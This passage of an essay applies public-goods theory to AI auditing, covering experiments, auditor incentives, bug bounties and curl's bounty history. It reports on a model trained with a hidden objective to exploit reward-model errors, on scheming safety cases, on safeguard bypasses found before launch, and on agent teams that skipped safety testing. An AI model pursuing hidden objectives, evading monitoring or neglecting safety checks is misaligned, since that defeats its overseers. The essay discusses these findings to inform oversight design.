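The good result for weakest link does not extend to large groups. The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). The players, students at Texas A&M University, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's smallest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

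Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that in groups of 14 to 16 people, 72% of the players had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the same two people played together in every round, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Pairs that changed partners after each round showed no clear trend.

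The players in the large groups understood the game. When the researchers made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds.

The players failed because they doubted each other. If everyone chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, a player needs to be only a little more than 50% sure that the other will choose 7. In a group of 15, a player who is 90% sure of each of the other 14 has only a 23% chance that all of them choose 7, and can expect to earn 37 cents by joining them. The player would need to be more than 95% sure of each for 7 to be the better choice.

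So effort can collapse even when nobody is lazy or selfish. People only need to suspect that someone in the group will be cautious, because that gives them good reason to be cautious themselves, and the next round's result then confirms the suspicion. The same could happen to the teams that guard the forty servers. If one team is 98% sure of each of the other 39, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them is careless, which would waste the first team's extra monitoring.

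In weak-link games, groups of two or three usually do fairly well, but in larger groups contributions tend to fall rapidly to the minimum, according to *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013). There are exceptions, including a game in which people did real work instead of choosing a number. Cartwright and colleagues tried letting one member of a group of four choose first, in public. Some groups then reached high effort, but most did not, which the researchers attribute mainly to the leaders. It made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or been picked at random.

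Hirshleifer's assumption that people will reach the highest weakest-link equilibrium therefore looks reasonable for two companies that work together regularly, but Cornes and Hartley's pessimism fits the evidence better for fifteen companies that cannot talk to each other.

### All three structures in groups of four

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) compared the three structures with 272 students in Valencia, in groups of four. Students kept what they did not contribute and received twice the group's average, smallest or largest contribution, depending on the structure. Each group played ten rounds together, then a surprise ten more.

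In some groups, the lowest contributor in each round received nothing from the project, unless all four had contributed the same amount. The excluded player's share either disappeared or went to the other members. The table gives the average contribution and, after the slash, the project's output, both as percentages of the maximum.

| Structure | Ordinary game | Lowest contributor excluded, share lost | Lowest contributor excluded, share goes to the others |
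|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 31 / 31 | 88 / 88 | 97 / 97 |
| Weakest link | 22 / 13 | 44 / 26 | 77 / 61 |
| Best shot | 35 / 79 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 100 |

In the ordinary game, the ranking is almost the reverse of the one Harrison and Hirshleifer found in pairs. Weakest link had the lowest contributions and by far the lowest output. Its players earned only about 4% more than if nobody had contributed, compared with 31% more under summation. There were only six groups each under weakest link and summation and twelve under best shot, so the difference between contributions of 22% and 31% could be chance, but the difference between outputs of 13% and 79% is much less likely to be.

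Best shot did well on output because one generous member is enough, but it was wasteful. On average, the four members together contributed 1.4 times one person's full allowance to reach a level that a single member could have reached with 0.79 of an allowance.

Excluding the lowest contributor nearly eliminated free riding under summation and best shot, but the improvement under weakest link was not statistically significant. The remaining members' return still depended on the lowest contribution, so those who contributed a lot lost money and soon cut back. Giving them the excluded member's share offset enough of that loss to keep most contributions high.

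Under best shot, exclusion led all four members to contribute almost everything they had, although one member's contribution would have been enough. Croson and colleagues report that exclusion raised efficiency, but they measure efficiency as earnings relative to the highest total possible under each set of rules, and exclusion lowers that total. The average member's actual earnings fell from about 2.2 times the allowance to about 2.0.

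*The Team Allocator Game* (Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues, 2021) tested a different incentive and also found that its effect depended on the structure. One member of each group of four could divide the project's proceeds as they pleased. These members mostly rewarded contributors and gave nothing to non-contributors. Contributions rose under summation and best shot but not under weakest link. Only the summation groups earned more as a result, so the extra contributions under best shot were wasted.

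### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in these games know exactly what each contribution achieves, whereas a company seldom knows how much checking will prevent a disaster. An experiment in Vienna included this kind of uncertainty. Students in groups of ten had 20 tokens each, and every member lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold. When the threshold was known, it was 15 tokens from each member under weakest link and 150 tokens in total under summation. When it was uncertain, it could be anything from 10 to 20 tokens per member, or from 100 to 200 for the group.

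All the groups played once in silence. The researchers then reshuffled them, and in the second round each member could announce a non-binding pledge and propose a total for the group. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Structure and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known | 30% | 60% |
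| Summation, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

Uncertainty about the threshold made groups much less likely to succeed under weakest link but made no significant difference under summation. Average contributions hardly changed under either structure. But when the weakest-link threshold was uncertain, about one person in twenty contributed nothing, and 40% of groups had a member who contributed less than the lowest possible threshold, so those groups were certain to fail. Under summation, other members could make up for such a person. Uncertainty over even a narrow range of thresholds, from 14 to 16 tokens, cut the success rate under weakest link from 90% to 46%.

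A known threshold gives everyone the same number to aim for, which may be why weakest-link groups with pledges did so well when they had one. Without a known threshold, a cautious member can reasonably aim lower than the others.

Pledges helped in all four cases, although nothing forced players to keep them. Under weakest link with a known threshold, 77% of players contributed exactly what they had pledged. The round with pledges always came second, so practice could explain part of the gain. However, players learned nothing about the first round's results before playing the second.

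The result for summation is less secure. In earlier experiments with almost the same game, uncertainty cut the success rate under summation from 80% to 7%, and players contributed only about half of what they had pledged. Those players had five practice rounds, in which they may have learned not to trust each other's pledges. If companies promise to test a shared AI model, the value of those promises will likewise depend on whether earlier ones were kept.

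### When effort is hidden

An auditor's effort is hard to observe, because a report of no faults can follow a thorough search of a sound system or a quick look at a bad one. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) shows how much it can matter whether effort is observable.

The players had 60 tokens each and formed new groups of five for each of ten games. Each token in a group's smallest contribution added ten tokens to a common fund. When the members shared the fund equally, contributions averaged 17 tokens and fell towards zero. Those groups ended up with 43% of the maximum possible earnings, less than the 50% they would have had if nobody had contributed.

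In another version, the members saw each other's contributions and then bargained over the fund. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, and a majority had to approve it. Contributions averaged 38 tokens, because members who had contributed more received more. An extra token contributed was associated with about 1.75 extra tokens from the fund. When the members bargained without seeing each other's contributions, this figure fell to about 0.6, and average contributions fell to 18.

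So the rewards that kept effort up depended on people being able to see that effort. Customers who bargain over an auditor's fee have less information about the auditor's effort, unless they can measure the work in some other way, such as by planting faults for the auditor to find.

Real auditors also have to work out the structure for themselves, while the researchers in all these games explained it to the players. Suppose two auditors each believe that the other could find any fault alone, when each has access to a different half of the system. Both may reduce their effort, and then nobody will search either half properly. The games can't show how often people make that mistake, because they rule it out.

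The stakes are also small. A player in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. Companies with millions at risk can phone each other, sign contracts and hire inspectors, so games played in silence may make cooperation look harder than it is. But hidden effort and an unknown structure make real cooperation harder than in the games. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the laboratory percentages are poor forecasts for oversight. The comparisons between structures are more useful, especially where several experiments agree.

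### Volunteers in larger groups

Goeree and colleagues found that their larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the formula for the volunteer's dilemma. They can explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. In the earlier example of fifty companies, each orders an audit about 3% of the time and nobody orders one 24% of the time. If each company instead ordered an audit 8% of the time, through misjudgement or public spirit, the chance that nobody did would fall below 2%. This small departure from the calculated best choice has a large effect because fifty companies make it. But the companies would then order four audits on average, when one would be enough.

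People also differed considerably in how often they volunteered, so some groups may have contained a member who nearly always did. In another experiment, with groups of three to about a hundred people, participants again volunteered more often than the formula predicts in most conditions, and they were better off as a result. A large pool of possible auditors is probably less dangerous than the formula implies, though duplicated work remains likely.

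### AI agents as players

AI systems now do part of the checking, so researchers have begun to test them in the same games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 language models that anyone can download, in groups of ten players. In their weakest-link game, each player lost half as much per unit of their own effort as they gained per unit of the group's smallest effort, the same ratio as in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment. Play was close to the best outcome 64% of the time, compared with only 2.4% in a public-goods game with the summation structure, where players got back at most half of each token they gave to the group.

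The models matched Hirshleifer's ranking better than groups of students do. One likely reason is that all ten players in a game were copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same choice when given the same instructions. A group of ten different models might do worse, because its result would depend on whichever model chose the lowest effort.

It is not clear whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that such models become free riders in public-goods games where players can punish each other. Kumar and colleagues found no such difference on average across their six games.

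AI groups can also coordinate less well as they grow. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) used a guessing game in which players learned only how close the whole group was to a target. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for language models than for people. Some people, but no AI agents, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left the other players with fewer changing guesses to adjust to. More people did this in larger groups.

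Models' behaviour in these games predicts the quality of their work too inconsistently to be a good basis for choosing AI checkers. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports, and they conclude that behaviour in the games predicts the quality of the work. But the relationships point in different directions. After they controlled for the models' general ability, models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, by about 2 points out of 100 for each standard deviation of effort, but about 10 points less complete. Models that gave more to their group in the public-goods game wrote less accurate reports.

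### Nine agents on one job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task instead of a game. A single agent, or a manager agent with eight programmer agents, had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

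The teams' software caught fewer cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's gap on the first job therefore did not predict its gap on the second.

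In the sepsis teams, agents were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the connection was weaker on the news job. The situation resembles a volunteer's dilemma, since one agent's test could have protected every patient. But the agents lost nothing by testing, so the usual reason for free riding was missing. They mostly kept to the parts of the software the manager had assigned them.

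Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for that safety did not reliably close it either. Making one programmer responsible, with permission to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team.

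## What to do when one capable auditor is enough

The remedy for a best-shot problem is for the parties that benefit from an audit to choose the most capable auditor they can find, share the cost of the audit, get the auditor access to the AI system and announce that it has the job. This is similar to giving one programmer responsibility for the whole system, which helped the sepsis teams.

### Sharing the cost of one audit

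If the parties share the cost, the one with the most at stake does not have to do the audit itself. In the earlier example, if the bank (value 20, cost 2 per unit) does the audit, it stops at a 90% chance of catching the fault, having spent 4.6. If the software firm (value 4, cost 1 per unit) does it and the two share the bill, the best level for the pair is about 96%, which costs 3.2.

Sharing the cost of an audit is harder with ten companies. In the earlier example, where each company values catching the fault at 4 and a unit of work costs 1, a company that audits alone stops at a 75% chance of catching it. That company gains 1.6 after paying for the work, and the other nine gain 3 each. If all ten split the cost of the best audit, which has a 97.5% chance of catching the fault, each gains 3.5, so even the former free riders are better off. But a company that stays out while the other nine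 pay gains 3.9.

A voluntary fund will therefore tend to lose members. Ten companies might prevent this with a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, because a company that refuses can then expect to gain at most 3. With ten thousand companies, at least one would probably refuse, so a tax or compulsory levy is more practical.

The appointment should be public, because companies that don't know whether anyone is auditing face the volunteer's dilemma. They also need to know what the auditor will leave out. If they hear only that somebody has "tested the model", they may stop looking for faults the auditor never planned to look for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, calls for every audit report to list the risks it excludes and why, such as a lack of money or being refused access.

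### What an auditor needs to see

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers had trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the program that rates answers during training, even where the ratings were mistaken. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, as ordinary customers do, and did not find it.

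One successful team would have been enough, so the other two that succeeded only confirmed the answer. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would be the one without access one time in four. The training data also contained documents describing the reward model's supposed mistakes, which gave a strong clue to anyone who searched it. There might be no such clue in the training data of a model that picked up a bad objective by accident.

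Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell outsiders how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
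| 2 | Several months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, part of the training data, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

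Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Level 1 would give an auditor access closer to that of the team that failed in Anthropic's game than to that of the three that succeeded. A clean result at level 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, though that level may still be a sensible place to start.

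Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, since a leak of model weights or trade secrets could be very damaging. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only some team members see the most sensitive material. If a company still refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

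### Checking an argument from outside

Auditors with little access can still learn something if the company publishes its reasoning. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled person to do this. Its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

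Six outsiders each spent about one day a week on the case for three months and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the argument covered the tools, memory and filters around the language model as well as the model itself. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees.

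The reviewers also found no analysis of how much rigour the possible harm called for, and no account of what behaviour would invalidate the safety case. The second omission matters because some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked are also commercially useful, so the company is working to improve them.

The reviewers also saw a more basic gap in the argument. DeepMind started from the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind attributed this premise to "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short appeal to experience. As counter-examples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a bad 2012 software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than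 $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths. The CrowdStrike failure is above it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and shows how far one bad change can spread under ordinary controls. DeepMind could reply that both were honest mistakes, and that a saboteur has the harder task of making a harmful change look innocent. That distinction is fair, but DeepMind did not make it when stating the premise.

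The review took about four person-months, which is little work for the number of gaps it found. But the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so they could not tell whether the missing analyses existed inside the company, or whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release the model. An auditor who could interview staff could have asked them about both.

### A government institute

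A government institute avoids the problem of companies that won't contribute, because taxpayers fund it and cannot opt out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, nearly two years of that budget. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's American counterpart would receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI's annual budget is almost nine times that at the newspaper's exchange rate.

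Brundage and colleagues estimated that the main organisations doing this kind of work had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Britain is therefore paying for a large share of a service that benefits people in many countries, including the country where most leading developers are based.

A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how widely one finding can spread. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, according to AISI, the best model had completed an easier simulated attack in only 3 of 10 attempts.

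AISI's result shows how quickly the underlying ability is growing, which every organisation with a network needs to know. It does not show what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI had to do the test only once, and a bank in Brazil can use that warning as easily as a hospital in Leeds. The best-shot structure covers only the discovery, because each organisation still has to secure its own network.

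Government institutes have weaknesses too. The New York Times reports that AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many have turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so others can't benefit from those findings.

AISI has no regulatory power and depends on others for access. The New York Times says AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, but AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because the training data may have helped the successful teams in Anthropic's game a lot.

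A political decision can also cut off an auditor's access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays reports in The Telegraph that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, and was reversing that decision in October 2026. If AISI had been the only auditor, the block would have left nobody outside the companies to test those models. A second public auditor protects against this only if the same decision would not also block it, so for American models it would probably have to be American.

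### A private auditor

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because a private firm can match industry salaries, hire specialists for a single job and sign the confidentiality agreements that companies expect. They also doubt that most governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Some of them work for METR or Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal. But their comparison with financial auditing is reasonable, and they are frank about that industry's failures, including Enron and Wirecard.

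The main danger is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year and the auditor finds an embarrassing fault. It expects four more years of work if it keeps quiet, so reporting the fault would put $4 million of fees at risk. If there is a 20% chance that the fault comes to light later and the scandal costs the auditor $10 million, silence has an expected cost of only $2 million. A dishonest auditor would keep quiet, and an honest one might find reasons to think the fault was minor.

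Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. A lead auditor would hold no shares in the company, its pay would not depend on the audit's result, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. A supervisory body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would make it riskier for the auditor to stay silent about problems.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earns the same from every client would need at least seven to stay under 15%, which is difficult when there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the limit might have to be higher or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

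Changing who pays would be more effective. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, but they say the evidence is too limited to recommend any one model. A levy would also collect money from companies that stay out of a voluntary fund. But if the developer still chose the auditor, the auditor would still have a reason to please it. Hiring a second auditor does not solve the problem either if the developer chooses and pays both.

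### A rival company

A rival AI company may have the most skilled staff and the best tools, and it has a strong motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues list as a promising recent development. But a rival also has a motive to exaggerate what it finds, and no developer will want to show a rival its training data. If two companies audit each other regularly, both may prefer to be lenient.

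These problems matter less when a rival can prove its finding, for example by showing a request that makes the model leak a password. A rival's claim that a model is safe, or that its developer is careless, is much harder to check. Rivals are therefore a useful extra source of findings, but a poor choice for the auditor everyone else relies on. The best choice for that role is probably a private or public auditor that the developer neither chooses nor pays, and that has a legal right to the access it needs.

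### Choosing a second auditor

Even an honest auditor with full access may miss one kind of fault. A second auditor can help if it tends to miss different faults, but the money could instead pay for more of the first one's time. Suppose the first auditor finds 80 of 100 faults for $1 million and might find 5 more for another $1 million. For the same amount, a less skilled auditor with different methods might find only 40, but 12 of them would be new. Hiring the second auditor is the better choice, but each new fault costs about $83,000 to find, compared with $12,500 for each of the first 80. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining faults could do.

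*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, shows what a different set of tests can add. On one set of challenges, some involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none in the most difficult group.

Both evaluators found a sharp increase in ability, which makes each result more credible. Irregular's test also left room for higher scores, whereas a model that breaks into Zero Energy every time has reached the top of AISI's scale. But both tests measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks and wouldn't have caught sycophancy like GPT-4o's, so a developer worried about sycophancy would need an auditor from a different field.

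### Signs that the problem is not best shot

If problems keep appearing where the auditor never looked, a more skilled auditor won't help much. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may control its best-known product well but not an internal tool with wider permissions. The agent in the Medicare breach was internal, so even a perfect test of OpenAI's public models might have revealed little about it.

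One such surprise proves little, because no auditor can look everywhere. A record of incidents is better evidence. If 15 of the 20 incidents in a year came from systems outside the audit, even a flawless auditor with the same scope could have prevented at most 5.

Another bad sign is when the auditor finds problems and nobody acts on them. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member said that before the launch of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including ways to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The member said that Anthropic had released the models anyway, and asked for AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, but did not confirm the rest.

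If the claim is true, a better auditor would not have changed the outcome, because the decision to release was Anthropic's. But the release was not necessarily reckless. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, so a rule against launching with any gap would block them all. The number of findings a company leaves unrepaired is therefore a poor measure by itself. A better one is the share of serious findings the company repairs before release, as long as the auditor decides which ones are serious.

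## What to do when many small efforts add up

When a thousand volunteers each test a different part of a model, the total amount of work they do matters, so nobody needs to work out which of them is the most capable. A funder can raise that total by paying for each finding, matching what others contribute, making faults easier to report, or simply adding money. In theory, adding money can achieve the least of these, even though it looks like the safest choice.

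In the ten-company example, each company values catching a serious fault at 4 and pays 1 for a unit of checking. Without outside funding, they buy 1.39 units in total and have a 75% chance of catching the fault. If a funder adds one unit for every unit they buy, a company that pays for one unit gets two. The companies then stop buying when 4 × 2 × exp(−X) = 1, where X is the total number of units, including the funder's. This gives X = ln 8, or about 2.08 units, and raises the chance of catching the fault to 87.5%.

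The funder has paid for 1.04 of those units. If it had given them outright, they would only have replaced the companies' own checking, but matching halves the price a company pays for its next unit. Refunding half of each company's bill would have the same effect. To reach the best level, 97.5%, the funder would have to add nine units for every one the companies bought. It would also have to verify the work, or companies might pass off ordinary debugging as safety testing.

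### When extra money changes nothing

A gift does not always displace other contributions completely. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each have 40 units of money to divide between their own business and checks on a model they all use. Each wants to maximise the money it keeps multiplied by the total that all three spend on checks. A company then does best to contribute until the money it keeps equals that total. With no outside help, each gives 10 and keeps 30. Together they would do best if each gave 20.

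| Change | Voluntary contributions of A, B and C | Total spent on checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 30 |
| A hands 5 to B | 5, 15, 10 | 30 |
| A hands 15 to B | 0, 23.3, 8.3 | 31.7 |
| An outside donor pays for 8 of checking | 8, 8, 8 | 32 |
| A levy takes 10 from each and spends it on checking | 0, 0, 0 | 30 |
| A levy takes 20 from each and spends it on checking | 0, 0, 0 | 60 |

When company A hands 5 to company B, A gives 5 less to checking and B gives 5 more, so the total stays the same. Economists call this neutrality. Peter Warr proved it in 1983, and Buchholz and Sandler discuss it in their survey of global public goods. Neutrality fails when a company loses more than it was contributing, because it cannot cut its contribution below zero. So to raise the total, a levy has to take more than the companies would have given anyway.

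The donor's 8 raises the total by only 2, because the companies cut their own contributions by 6 and keep that money in their businesses. That is still better than moving money between companies that already contribute. Money from a company that has been giving nothing would help in the same way. The example assumes that companies care only about the total. If they also wanted credit for their own contributions, the offset would be smaller.

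The makers of curl, a free data-transfer tool, learned how hard it can be to raise such money. In 2018 they joined Bountygraph, a scheme meant to collect money from companies and pay it to people who found security flaws. In *to bounty or not to bounty*, Stenberg (2018) told the curl mailing list that Bountygraph had barely started when it closed, largely because it had trouble getting companies to contribute.

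### Whether more searchers find more faults

A bounty brings in people who have no stake of their own in a safer product. The case for inviting as many of them as possible rests partly on the programmer Eric Raymond's saying, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Maillart, Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016), using reward records from 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne.

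The number of rewarded finds grew in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers in a programme. A programme with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.1 times as many finds. This is close to summation, and perhaps slightly better, but it does not prove that recruiting more people causes the extra finds. A popular product with many flaws will attract more researchers and also give them more to find. The data are also records of rewards, so they may leave out people who searched and found nothing, which would make finds rise with the number of researchers almost automatically.

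The rate of finds fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 as programmes aged. A programme following this pattern gets about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Twitter's programme was an exception, with finds arriving at an almost constant rate.

Individual researchers also ran out of things to find. Maillart and colleagues calculated an expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of finds by the total reward for them. Within one programme, this payoff was only about a third as large for the tenth find as for the first, although later finds paid more. Across all programmes, it was about one and a half times as large for the tenth as for the first. Researchers therefore have a financial incentive to move on to other programmes. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme that opened in a month was associated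 with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. A new bounty for faults in AI models may likewise draw some of its testers from existing bounties.

For this reason, Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to recruit new people instead of trying harder to keep the successful ones. They also suggest drawing attention to major updates, when there are new faults to find, and cutting rewards when organisers have more reports than they can handle.

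The contributions are very unequal. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, cites research in which a few people submitted the most and the best reports and earned most of the money. The number of users registered with HackerOne, 300,000, is therefore a poor measure of how much searching takes place. A large crowd may still be worth inviting, because nobody knows beforehand who the best searchers will be.

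### The backdoor in XZ Utils

On 29 March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund announced that someone had planted a backdoor (a secret means of access) in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Freund had noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power. In one comparison, a login attempt that normally failed after 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund says in the announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), "I am *not* a security researcher". The compromised versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

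The best argument for having many people look is that nobody choosing an auditor would have known to pick Freund. Suppose 10,000 people had used the compromised versions, and each had one chance in 10,000 of noticing the delay and tracing its cause. The chance that at least one of them would have succeeded is 63%. With 1,000 people, it would be less than 10%.

But people who read the code had missed the backdoor. One part was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, and the rest was disguised as test files. Its author was also working to remove errors it caused. If the backdoor had not slowed logins, Freund might never have looked. We also hear only about the backdoors that somebody finds, so we can't infer from one success how often a crowd succeeds.

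Having many users helps most when a fault leaves traces in ordinary use. A model with a planted fault that only a secret phrase triggers may behave perfectly for a hundred million people who never type the phrase.

### Why curl stopped paying for findings

Reading every report can be a bigger burden on a bounty programme than paying the rewards. Curl started its second bounty programme in April 2019, this time with money from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. The programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) on Stenberg's blog. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in faults that AI models had made up.

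A report with a 4% chance of earning $1,150 was worth $46 on average to its sender, and an AI model could write one for much less. The maintainers had to read it. Curl had a security team of seven, and assessing a report could take from hours to several days, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. If the average is four hours, the team spends 100 hours on reports for each real vulnerability when 4% of reports are right, and about 27 hours when 15% are.

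Milder measures did not work. The Linux news site LWN describes a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. A reporter Stenberg banned could open a new account the next day.

A refundable deposit might have worked better. If senders had lost $50 whenever a report was wrong, a report with a 4% chance of being right would have cost its sender an average of $48 in lost deposits and earned an average of $46 in rewards. Stenberg considered a similar idea, a fee for reporting, but objected that collecting money from people in many countries is complicated and that a fee would put off some who had found real problems. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

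By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). That is at least six times as many real vulnerabilities a month as in 2025, reported for no reward. The improvement in quality is more likely due to better AI models than to the end of the bounty. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and one of those projects, Ruby, had been paying bounties in January.

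Curl's decision looks right for curl, which now pays nothing for findings and still gets more than it can handle. But it may not be right for other projects. Curl has billions of installations, so finding a flaw in it brings a researcher some prestige, while a small company's AI model might attract no researchers without a reward.

### When AI does the searching

AI has made searching for faults much less work than sorting through the results. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week. In October 2026 it received about ten a day for several days (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). If each took four hours, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time. Almost none of the reports were made up any more, and all of the hundreds from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent (Stenberg 2026, *ignore the slop*).

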